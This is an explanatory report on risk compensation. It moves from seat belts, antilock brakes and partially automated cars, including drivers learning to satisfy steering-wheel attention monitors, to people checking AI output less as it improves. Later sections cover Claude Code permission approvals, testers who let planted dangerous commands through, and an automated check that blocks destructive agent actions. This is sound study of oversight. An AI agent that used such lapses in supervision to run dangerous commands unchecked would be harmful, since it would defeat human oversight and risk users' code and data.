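Britain's seat-belt law was a clearer test, because the prediction came first. Adams argued that drivers who felt safer would endanger pedestrians and cyclists, and that extra deaths among them would soon cancel the lives saved inside cars. Pfafferott reports that Parliament responded by requiring scientific studies of the law's effects, and that two years later the results showed Adams's fears had not come true. Pfafferott gives no figures, so the results rule out the large shift Adams predicted but not necessarily a small one.

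An OECD expert group reviewed the research in 1990. It judged that seat belts had improved safety and that nobody had proved that drivers adapted to them, although comparisons of accident figures had often led people to suspect it. For ABS, the group judged that the evidence proved that drivers adapted, but not that the brakes improved safety. The later American data show a benefit in less serious crashes.

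The participants in Gamble and Walker's bicycle-helmet experiment were not cycling, so the result can't show how many extra crashes, if any, wearing a helmet causes, or whether those crashes would outweigh the protection a helmet gives in a fall.

### How much of the benefit drivers give up

| Measure | Design | Behaviour change | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antilock brakes | Munich taxis, drivers assigned at random | Less attention, overestimated safety | Similar crash rates, possibly less harm |
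| Antilock brakes | 213 taxis filmed near Oslo | Shorter gaps, no difference in speed | Not measured |
| Antilock brakes | 7,464 vehicles on Ohio highways | No significant difference in speed after adjustment | Not measured |
| Antilock brakes | 80 drivers on a closed course | Faster driving after practice with ABS | Not measured |
| Antilock brakes | US crashes, 1995–2007 | Not measured | Fatal crashes −1% (not significant), all crashes −6% in cars |
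| Stability control | US crashes up to 2004 | Not measured | Fatal crashes −14% in cars, −28% in light trucks and vans |
| US car safety standards | Accident statistics, 1947–72 | Inferred from deaths and accidents | None according to Peltzman, but disputed |
| British seat-belt law | Official studies after the law | Predicted harm to others did not appear | Positive, according to the OECD group's verdict on belts |
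| Bicycle helmets | Laboratory experiment | More risk-taking in tests | Not measured |

None of these studies gives a reliable percentage for the offset. For ABS, a rough calculation gives about 90%, but that includes every reason ABS fell short of the forecast, and compensation may account for only a small part of it. The calculation compares a German forecast of at least a 10% reduction in severe crashes with a 1% fall in fatal crashes in American cars. The forecast also included severe crashes that killed nobody, and it may have been too optimistic. Misuse of the brake pedal and loss of grip may also explain part of the shortfall.

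The evidence suggests that drivers offset part of a safety device's benefit by changing how they drive, and that the size of the offset varies with the device. It is probably small for seat belts and larger for brakes that drivers have learned to rely on, especially if, like taxi drivers, they gain from saving time. A complete offset seems unusual, and even the Munich study, which comes closest to showing one, may have found less harm with ABS. Studded tyres, which grip better on ice, may be more typical. The OECD group concluded that drivers adapted to them but that the tyres still made driving safer.

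## How drivers adapt to cars that partly drive themselves

Partial automation, unlike antilock brakes, takes over a large part of the driving. It combines adaptive cruise control, which holds the speed the driver has chosen and slows the car behind slower traffic, with lane centring, which steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. The driver has to watch the road and take over as soon as something goes wrong. Tesla's Autopilot, Volvo's Pilot Assist and General Motors' Super Cruise all work this way.

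Much of the research on these systems comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an industry-funded American group. IIHS (2024) reports that more than half of the new models on sale in 2023 offered partial automation, as standard or as an option.

### The component that a track test leaves out

Automatic emergency braking acts only when a collision is close, so a driver can forget that the car has it. Partial automation acts all the time and changes the driver's job from driving to supervising. IIHS warns that this can bore drivers and give them a false sense of security.

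The car can't handle every situation, so its safety depends on two numbers:

crashes per mile = situations per mile that the car can't handle × the chance that the driver doesn't step in.

Suppose a car meets a situation it can't handle once every 1,000 miles, and an attentive driver fails to step in once in 1,000 times. That gives one crash per million miles. A better car might meet such a situation only once every 5,000 miles, but if its driver has stopped paying much attention and fails to step in once in 100 times, it crashes once every 500,000 miles, twice as often as the first car.

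A track test can measure the first number but is a poor measure of the second, because a professional on a test track has good reason to stay alert. Even a warning may not keep ordinary drivers attentive. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers told drivers to watch for an unexpected failure of the automation. The drivers still turned to other tasks and did not recover when the automation failed.

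### A month with a Volvo

Researchers at IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab fitted cars with cameras and lent them to volunteers for about four weeks to see what drivers do when they get used to partial automation. After some training, the volunteers used the cars as their own.

The first results for Pilot Assist came from ten people who drove Volvo S90s. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) now carries a correction because the researchers found errors in their video coding. According to the correction, the drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

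The second figure seems to have the wrong comparison. When Reagan and colleagues analysed the same group again, the odds of driving with both hands off the wheel in the last two weeks were 17 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving. They were about ten times as high as with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks. Both estimates are very uncertain (the 95% interval for the first runs from 3 to 88), and the behaviour remained uncommon, rising from 0.5% of the time to 6.2%.

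Reagan and colleagues added two groups, for a total of 29 drivers. They looked at driving above 25 mph on motorways and similar roads, and counted tasks that need the eyes and hands, such as eating, grooming, holding a phone or using the car's screen.

| Share of time on such tasks | Weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, manual driving | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| Group A, Pilot Assist | 5.7% | 18.8% |
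| Group B, manual driving | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| Group B, Pilot Assist | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Group C, manual driving | 15.2% | 18.7% |
| Group C, Pilot Assist | 31.8% | 33.7% |

Drivers in groups A and B were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, presumably because they didn't yet trust it. A trial that ended after two weeks would have suggested that the system made them more attentive. But in the second half of the month, the time they spent on other tasks with Pilot Assist more than tripled. Group C spent about a third of its time on other tasks from the start.

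The groups also adapted in different ways. Group B almost never let go of the wheel, and its use of phones and the car's controls while driving with Pilot Assist fell from 6.7% of the time to 1.3%. A researcher who measured only wheel-holding and the use of phones and controls would have reported an improvement. But the share of time the same drivers spent on eating, grooming and similar tasks rose from 1.1% to 24%.

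These percentages come from very little driving. In the last two weeks, the ten people in group B used Pilot Assist for a combined 0.6 hours, and 24.7% of that is about nine minutes. One or two drivers could account for most of those minutes. Group A used it for one hour. The increase in group B was statistically significant, but the increase in group A fell just short of significance.

Some of the increase may also come from a change in who was still using the system. In the earlier analysis, the researchers thought some people had tried Pilot Assist cautiously and then stopped using it. If cautious users drop out, the average distraction among the remaining users rises even if no individual driver has changed.

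It isn't clear why group C was so different. Its members drove after one software update had kept the automated steering on more continuously and another had made the warnings more urgent. The researchers had also recruited people who drove more on highways, and their training emphasized the benefits of the automation more. Any of these could have mattered. The group provided most of the data, with about 26 hours of Pilot Assist. Its result is in some ways the more worrying one because heavy users account for most of the miles driven with these systems.

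The evidence is mixed. McDonnell and colleagues, whose work Reagan and colleagues also discuss, measured drivers' mental workload before and after six weeks with partial automation. Afterward, workload was higher with the automation on than in manual driving. It had fallen since the first drive only on a simple stretch of interstate, where drivers may feel they have attention to spare.

Experienced users, though, describe the same habits as the volunteers. CBT News' *Many drivers using partially automated vehicles treat them as fully self-driving* reports an IIHS survey of regular users of Super Cruise, Autopilot or Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. They said they were more likely to do things like eat or text with the system on than when driving unassisted.

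More distraction may not lead to more crashes, because eating a sandwich should be safer in a car that stays in its lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead than in one that doesn't. Reagan and colleagues ask whether this support outweighs the extra distraction it encourages, but a study of 29 people is too small to settle this.

### Choosing a higher speed

Drivers using adaptive cruise control can also take more risk by setting a higher speed. Monfort, Reagan and colleagues (2022), in *Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering*, followed 40 Boston-area drivers for about four weeks in either a Volvo S90 or a Range Rover Evoque. In free-flowing traffic, the probability of speeding was 77% in manual driving, 95% with adaptive cruise control and 96% when lane centring was also on.

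They also exceeded the limit by slightly more. IIHS's *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021) reports that the difference was largest where the limit was 55 mph. Speeders there averaged about 8 mph over the limit, and they drove a little more than 1 mph faster with the systems on than in manual driving.

IIHS calculates that an extra 1 mph raises the risk of a fatal crash by about 10%. The researchers didn't study any crashes, so this figure comes from a standard formula and leaves out everything else the system does. Adaptive cruise control usually keeps a longer gap than human drivers and responds sooner when the car ahead slows down. To offset the extra speed, its other effects would have to cut the risk of a fatal crash by about 9% (1.10 × 0.91 ≈ 1).

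Drivers could behave this way without feeling safer, although it looks like risk compensation. Both cars had a button that changed the set speed in steps of 5 mph, which IIHS thinks may explain part of the extra speed. Cruise control also holds a steady speed, which may explain part of the rise from 77% to 95%. Someone using the pedal to drive 5 mph over the limit will sometimes drift below the limit, while cruise control keeps the car above it. If these are the reasons, a different button or a cap on the set speed might help more than a warning about overconfidence. IIHS points out that a cap could also discourage risky drivers from using the system.

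### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

Crash records include the effects of any adaptation, as they did for stability control. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an IIHS affiliate, compared insurance claims for Nissan and BMW cars with different equipment. In *Convenience or safety system?* (2024), Cicchino then compared police-reported crashes of the same cars in 17 American states.

| Equipment | Nissan, claims for damage to others | BMW, claims for damage to others | Nissan, rear-end crashes |
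|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warning and automatic emergency braking | −8% | −13% | −49% |
| The same plus adaptive cruise control | No further benefit | −25% | −54% |
| The same plus lane centring | No further benefit | No further benefit | −62% |

Each figure is a comparison with cars that had none of these features. Automatic emergency braking clearly helps. The insurance figures show no added benefit from partial automation, but they could miss one because they don't record whether the system was on or what kind of road the car was on. Cicchino notes that interstates accounted for only 10% of American crashes in 2021. If drivers used partial automation for half of their interstate driving, and it prevented a fifth of the crashes they would have had during that driving, total crashes would fall by just 1%.

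Cicchino therefore looked only at the types of crash that partial automation might prevent, and separated motorways from other roads. The Nissan results at first suggested a benefit. A 62% reduction in rear-end crashes, rather than 54%, leaves 17% fewer of them. Crashes in which the car left its lane were also 44% less common with ProPILOT Assist and lane-departure prevention than without them.

But the benefit was just as large on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would hardly ever use the system. Below 37 mph, its lane centring works only when there is another vehicle to follow. Something else about these cars or their owners was probably responsible. Headlights are one possible cause, since the Nissans with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better ones, and the differences in crash rates were greatest in the dark.

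Similarly, the BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had a more capable version of automatic braking, so the 25% reduction in claims may have little to do with cruise control. Cicchino could study only lane-departure crashes for these cars, and found no significant benefit from partial automation.

Other comparisons are no more encouraging. Cicchino cites a study of General Motors cars that found no meaningful difference in motorway crash risk between cars with and without Super Cruise. Tesla's published crash rates are lower with Autopilot on, but people use it mostly on motorways, which are safer anyway. Goodall adjusted for this and found a smaller difference than Tesla had reported. However, a study of Cadillac drivers found that they braked hard less often with Super Cruise on than when driving manually under similar conditions.

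This evidence doesn't establish that drivers have offset the benefit of partial automation, because nobody has a good estimate of how large that benefit would be if they stayed as attentive as before. It might be close to zero, because automatic braking already prevents up to half of rear-end crashes and partial automation relies on similar sensors. Distraction could also be cancelling a real benefit. Crash records would look the same in both cases, so only studies of behaviour, such as the Volvo trial, can help to distinguish them.

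The cars in these comparisons date from 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may do better. In 2024 David Harkey, the president of IIHS, compared partial automation to power windows and heated seats. By July 2026 he was more positive. WTOP's *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026) quotes him as saying these systems "can also have a positive safety benefit", although he still worried that they would encourage distraction. WTOP gives no figures to support his change of view.

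Nearly every new car and light truck in the United States now has automatic braking, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). Drivers benefit from it without having to learn anything, switch it on or pay attention in a new way.

### Drivers learn how the monitoring works

If a car relies on the driver's attention for safety, a lapse in attention can cause a crash. Reagan and colleagues write that federal investigators found driver inattention had played a major role in several fatal crashes with partial automation. In 2020 Ian Reagan of IIHS said that every such investigation the institute had seen had found this. These crashes are not a representative sample, as he and his colleagues acknowledge, but they made it hard to treat attention as purely the driver's responsibility. A manufacturer that sells a car needing supervision can also try to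 make sure the driver supervises it.

Carmakers usually try to keep drivers attentive by monitoring them. A car can't detect what a driver is thinking, so engineers use a measurable substitute. Some cars have cameras that track the driver's eyes or head, and others have sensors in the steering wheel that detect touch or turning force. If the driver seems to have stopped paying attention, the car gives a reminder, followed by more insistent ones if the driver doesn't respond.

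Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied how people adapt to these reminders. Fourteen drivers who had never used partial automation, twelve of them men, each had a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Together they drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on. At the time, Autopilot checked for attention by detecting force on the steering wheel, and its warnings went through four stages:

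1. A silent message asks the driver to turn the wheel slightly, and a blue light flashes on the screen.
2. The car sounds one short tone, and the light flashes faster.
3. The car sounds two tones.
4. The tone becomes continuous. The car slows down, and the driver can't use Autopilot again for the rest of the trip.

Drivers can stop the sequence of warnings by nudging the steering wheel or turning one of the small dials on it. The warnings sometimes skipped a stage, but the first usually lasted up to 15 seconds before the system escalated.

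| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders only, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Warnings that went further, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts, all drivers | 9 | 1 |
| Drivers with a hand on the wheel when the warning began | 80% | 43% |

The rate of silent reminders rose by 26%, to about one every three miles. A manufacturer that tracked only the serious warnings would see only improvement, because their rate fell by 64%. Around the time of the silent reminders, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. They also looked away from the road more and spent more time on things unrelated to driving. After a reminder ended, they let go of the wheel again about a second sooner.

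The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the car before it did something unpleasant. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), Harkey said that if a system trains people to think attention means nudging the wheel, "then that's exactly what they'll do".

The sensor was a poor measure of attention to begin with. In about half of the first-stage reminders, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the car to detect. The same was true at the start of eight of the nine lockout sequences in which the researchers could see the driver's hands. A driver looking at a phone could satisfy the sensor with a knee, and in 3% of cases drivers did stop the warning with a knee or another part of the body. Some Tesla owners have told interviewers that they defeat the sensors so they don't have to respond at all.

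The Tesla study can't show that people paid less attention overall. Mueller and colleagues analysed only the warnings and the ten seconds before and after each one, not whole trips, and could not code where the driver was looking in about a third of the first-stage reminders. Shorter lapses may be safer than long ones, so some of the change could be an improvement. The drivers were getting used to an unfamiliar car as well as to Autopilot, and nobody knows whether their behaviour had settled by the fourth week.

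Lockouts seem to have worked, but the evidence comes mostly from one driver, who had 12 of the 16 lockouts and responded faster as the month went on. Three drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on after a lockout, two of them within two seconds, so slowing the car without locking them out would probably not have been enough.

IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reports that 11 of the first 14 systems rated poor for their safeguards, two marginal and only one, from Lexus, acceptable. Reagan and colleagues suggest monitoring both the eyes and the hands, and letting drivers steer a little without switching off the lane centring, so that they have a reason to keep hold of the wheel. Resting a knee on the wheel is less likely to fool a camera, but a driver can still look at the road without paying attention to it.

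Mueller and colleagues also suggest that the car could give quicker and stronger warnings to drivers who keep letting go of the wheel. They think earlier reminders and faster escalation in general might leave drivers less time for other things, but they haven't tested this. A test would need to last at least several weeks, because drivers could learn the new timing just as they learned the old one.

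## Why people check AI output less as it improves

A person who reads an AI system's answers, drafts or code before using them has much the same job as a driver supervising a car that steers itself. Most of the output is fine and checking takes time, so people tend to check less as the system gets better. This is often sensible, but it becomes overreliance when someone accepts an output that would have been worth checking.

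### How a more accurate system can let more errors through

The number of errors that reach the finished work depends on the system and on the person checking it:

errors that get through = error rate × (1 − share caught).

A better system can leave more errors in the finished work, as with the drafting tool described earlier. If a system has a 10% error rate and users catch 80% of the errors, the finished work has a 2% error rate. If the system's error rate then falls to 5% but users catch only 50% of the errors, the rate in the finished work rises to 2.5%.

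Write e₁ and c₁ for the old error rate and the share caught, and e₂ and c₂ for the new ones. The better system lets more errors through if e₂(1 − c₂) > e₁(1 − c₁), which is the same as

(1 − c₂)/(1 − c₁) > e₁/e₂.

In words, the share of errors that the user misses has to grow by a larger factor than the error rate fell. If the error rate halves, the share missed has to more than double, in this case from 20% to over 40%. To keep the total at 2%, the user would have to catch these shares:

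| New error rate | Share the user must still catch |
|---|---|
| 10% | 80% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 4% | 50% |
| 2.5% | 20% |
| 2% or less | None |

Once the error rate is below 2%, the new system is better even if nobody checks it. The danger is therefore greatest for systems that have improved a lot but still need checking. The danger also depends on the user having checked carefully before the improvement. Someone who missed 60% of the old system's errors is better off when the error rate halves, even if they stop checking, because the new system makes only 50% as many errors.

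The share of errors a user catches can also fall when the user is just as careful as before, because developers may fix the obvious errors first. Suppose the old system made six obvious errors and four subtle ones, and the user caught all the obvious ones and half the subtle ones, or 8 out of 10. If the new system makes one obvious error and the same four subtle ones, the same user catches 3 out of 5. The share caught drops from 80% to 60%, but two errors get through in both cases.

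### When checking less makes sense

Suppose that a check takes 2 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and that an error that gets through takes an hour to fix. Checking an output saves, on average, the error rate × 0.8 × 60 minutes. At an error rate of 5%, that is 2.4 minutes, so the check is just worth doing. At 3%, it is 1.4 minutes, so the user would save time by stopping. The break-even error rate is 2/(0.8 × 60), or about 4.2%.

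If a user checks every output when the error rate is 10% and stops checking when it falls to 3%, the share of outputs with uncaught errors rises from 2% to 3%. But the time they spend on checking and repairs falls from 3.2 minutes per output to 1.8. A rise in uncaught errors is therefore not enough to show overreliance.

The calculation changes if other people lose time to the errors. If each error wastes ten hours in total, and the person checking loses only one of them, checking saves time overall at any error rate above about 0.4%. But the person checking still has a reason to stop once the rate falls to 4.2%. Similarly, pedestrians bear some of the risk when a driver decides how fast to go.

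Users also have to know the error rate, and they learn it mostly by checking. If a system is wrong 5% of the time, about one user in five will see no errors in the first 30 outputs. If those users stop checking, they may not find out that they were lucky.

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, shows how a sensible person can make worse decisions with a better AI. His model describes a recruiter who gets an AI's verdict on each candidate and can either accept it or look into the case. Looking into it always gives the right answer but takes effort, with a cost C measured as a fraction of the value of a correct decision. The recruiter makes the effort only if the chance that the AI is wrong about this candidate is greater than C. If C is 0.1 and half the candidates are good, the model gives these results:

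| Accuracy of the AI alone | Candidates the recruiter looks into | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0 |
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 85% | 49% | 1.6% |
| 95% | 16% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 3% | 0.2% |

The recruiter gains from every improvement, because the effort saved outweighs the extra mistakes. An employer who cares only about mistakes would prefer the 75% AI to the 85% one. The model makes poor AI look too good, since it assumes that a recruiter who tries never makes a mistake. Dell'Acqua acknowledges this, but expects the conflict between accuracy and effort to remain in a more realistic version.

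### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters hired through a freelancing website. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and judged only whether the candidate's mathematical ability was above a certain level. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so he knew the right answers. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

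He randomly assigned participants to an AI that was always right, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was. Participants judged four applications without help, then eight with the AI and feedback on their answers, and finally the 32 that counted, without feedback.

Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI made more accurate decisions than those with the 85% accurate AI. They also spent longer on each application and were less likely to accept the AI's choice automatically. The difference came from the more experienced recruiters, who were better able to improve on the AI's advice. But experienced recruiters did worse with the perfect AI, because overruling it was always a mistake.

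Checking an AI's answers can add errors as well as remove them. Suppose an AI is right 85% of the time, and a recruiter corrects 30% of its errors but also overrules 10% of its correct answers. The recruiter's final answers will be wrong 19% of the time (15% × 0.7 + 85% × 0.1), compared with 15% if the recruiter had accepted every answer.

Some people would be more accurate if they copied the AI's answers. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports on workers who had advice from an AI that was right 85% of the time. None was more accurate than the AI when working alone, and all improved with its help, but only 24.7% exceeded 85% accuracy with it. The share was 18.5% when an HR specialist could see how much they relied on the AI. Making people ashamed of relying on an AI can also make them less accurate.

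Dell'Acqua's experiment shows that recruiters with high-quality AI made less effort, but it can't show that they became worse at their jobs. They worked without AI only at the start, before it could have affected their skill. The experiment therefore doesn't support Ethan Mollick's claim, quoted in Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), that these recruiters became "less skilled in their own judgment". It also involved an hour of work on artificial applications, so it can't show how recruiters would behave after a year.

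### Less effort, lost skill and bolder use

People often treat these as one problem, but they need different tests and different remedies:

| Effect | What changes | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Less effort | People could find the error but don't look carefully | Plant errors while they are using the AI |
| Lost skill | People look carefully but no longer recognise the error | Take the AI away and test them |
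| Bolder use | People give the AI harder or riskier tasks | Record which tasks they give it and what could go wrong |

The share of errors a reviewer catches is the share of outputs they examine, which depends on effort, times the share of errors they recognise in those outputs, which depends on skill. A reviewer who used to examine every output and recognise 80% of errors might now examine 70% and recognise 70%, and so catch only 49%. Reminding them to be careful would at best raise this to 70%, because a reminder doesn't restore lost skill.

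Bolder use raises the error rate or the harm each error does, even if the user checks as well as before. Only bolder use is risk compensation in the strict sense, where people take more risk because they feel better protected. Someone who checks less may just be saving time, and someone who has lost a skill didn't choose to lose it. Road researchers have sometimes used the term more loosely; the Munich taxi researchers, for example, included reduced attention.

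### Doctors working without the AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some clinics use an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and after the centres introduced it.

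The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Nineteen experienced doctors performed the 1,443 examinations. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

But nobody assigned the examinations at random. According to the review, the patients may have differed, or detection may have changed over those months because of the season or something else. For example, if doctors used the AI mainly on patients who were more likely to have adenomas, they would have found fewer in the others. The doctors were still using the AI for some patients, so they may have got into the habit of searching less thoroughly rather than lost skill.

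Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm, whether or not it was an adenoma.

| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
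| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | Not compared | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more growths with the AI. They seemed to keep some of that improvement afterwards, but it almost disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor had performed each examination. The three doctors who did the fewest examinations in the final phase had found relatively few growths from the start, so the group's average rose partly because they contributed less to it. Neither group got significantly worse. Six doctors had lower detection rates at the end than at the start, five had higher rates and two had about the same.

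The Polish and Norwegian results can both be right. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be strongest while doctors switch between working with and without AI, and may fade after the AI is removed. A hospital that uses AI every day and loses it for an afternoon during an outage is more like the Polish case.

The Norwegian trial is also weaker evidence against lost skill than it first appears. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish one. The AI didn't help these doctors while they had it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose skill. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

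Evidence about other skills has a similar gap. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that researchers need to measure what people can do without AI separately from how well they perform with it. In the paper's pilot, students scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than in supervised exams without it. But the assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to AI. Similarly, an increase in the code programmers produce with AI doesn't show how well they could write or review code on their own.

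### Approving more and interrupting more

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and edits programs, runs commands and continues to the next step by itself. By default it has long asked permission before each action, but users could tell it to stop asking.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. This looks like growing neglect, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working. They did so in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

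The two changes make sense together. Users who stop approving each action can no longer refuse a bad one in advance, so they have to watch the agent and interrupt it when needed. Approving 40 harmless file edits one by one also uses up attention that a user might need for the one decision that matters. Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise differently and haven't necessarily stopped supervising.

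Users who interrupt an agent more often aren't necessarily supervising it better. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32%), but in 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures measure how often users stepped in, but not how often they should have. People who dislike the agent also probably stop using it well before 750 sessions, so the experienced users may have trusted it more from the start.

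Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on whether people notice a dangerous action. The 1,053 paid professional testers knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through a session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They probably made less effort as the session went on, since people don't forget what a dangerous command looks like that quickly. Some of the drop could also reflect which testers got that far, because those who click through requests without reading them reach the fiftieth sooner.

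The testers may have been less careful than they would be at work, because they were in a test environment with none of their own code at risk. But in ordinary use people approve 97% of permission requests. That rate could be right if nearly all the requests are harmless. Users reject 39% of the whole plans the agent presents, though, so they do seem to read some of what it shows them. They may pay more attention to a few important questions than to a long series of small ones.

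### What happened when output doubled

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. About 90% of pull requests were labeled as written by AI.

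Review became much thinner:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company was also producing 3.1 times as many pull requests in total. In early 2025, about 11 of every 100 had no human review. By April 2026, the company was producing 310 for every 100 it had produced in early 2025, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review.

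Code quality should have fallen if people had stopped catching errors, but He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop. The share of pull requests that developers merged into the product fell only from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

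Trust in AI doesn't seem to be the main reason for the thinner review. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those written by AI were as likely as the others to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled, so careful review covered a smaller share of the code.

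Other studies of code review also suggest caution about blaming AI for lower review rates. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. Human review was typically 8.1 percentage points less common for pull requests with traces of AI than for others. But the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so the gap may have more to do with who uses AI than with AI itself. Contributors the paper calls "fleet operators" had a review rate of about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, compared with about 80% for others. In projects that stayed active throughout, the fleet operators' rate later fell to about 40%.

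*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without any explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than those written by people, although they were merged faster. The paper suggests that agents may get smaller, better-defined tasks, which are quicker to review.

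### What reverts can and cannot reveal

Before anyone reverts a change, someone has to notice that it is faulty and decide that undoing it is the best solution. So

revert rate = faulty changes merged × share that people notice × share of those that they undo.

A flat revert rate is good evidence against a large amount of obviously broken code, because people would notice if the product stopped working. It is much weaker evidence about faults that nobody notices quickly. Suppose 2% of merged changes are faulty and people find and undo half of them, so the revert rate is 1%. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 4% but people find and undo only a quarter of them, the revert rate is still 1%, while the share of faulty changes left in the product triples from 1% to 3%. If people who review less of the code also understand less of it, they may well find a smaller share of the faults.

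Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. He and colleagues looked for such repairs, but they couldn't link a repair to its cause because they had no information about which files each change affected. They say their measures miss some defects, as well as outages and code that is hard to maintain. A security hole could stay in the product for years without affecting the revert rate.

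He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which AI-assisted code was no harder for later developers to work on, but also other research that found more technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make future work harder. So the quality of the company's code remains uncertain. A blind expert review of a random sample of merged changes from before and after would help. Even if the share of faulty changes stayed the same, 3.1 times as many pull requests would produce about three times as many faults.

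### Do safeguards lead to bolder use?

Some evidence suggests that people give agents more freedom on harder tasks. Anthropic reported in February that it found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks sent through its programming interface, but 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler or looking for unknown security flaws. But complex tasks have so many steps that approving each one is impractical, and these figures don't show that people took on complex tasks because they felt protected.

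The agent's longest stretches of work show a similar trend. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was steady, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models, so growing trust may have contributed. Turn length then fell somewhat, while the number of users doubled. People were using the agent more boldly, but that could be because it was more capable and their projects were more ambitious, rather than because they felt safer.

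Auto mode is closer to a real test. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans in August 2026. An automated check examines each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers, who had blocked 13.6%.

Peltzman's argument about cars can also be made about a safeguard like this. The check lowers the risk of leaving an agent alone, so people leave it alone for longer. All of Hedlund's conditions for compensation are met: users notice that the requests have stopped, they are directly affected, they save time and they are free to set bigger tasks. Anthropic presents longer unattended runs as a benefit, saying that auto mode makes it more practical to leave an agent running for hours. It also reports that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more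 pull requests, although keen users may have been more productive anyway.

The company's own decision to remove human approval from the normal process also fits the argument. It did so because the check did better than people in its tests. A developer with a better safeguard can release a product that acts more freely, just as a driver with better brakes can follow the car ahead more closely.

However, bolder use would cancel the benefit only if agents attempted nearly eight times as many dangerous commands. In the experiment, people let 86.4% of these commands through, while auto mode let through 11%. If people are more careful with their own code and catch half, agents would still have to attempt about four and a half times as many. But these figures treat every dangerous command as equally harmful, and an agent that someone trusts with a company's main database can do more damage with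 one command than with many in a practice folder.

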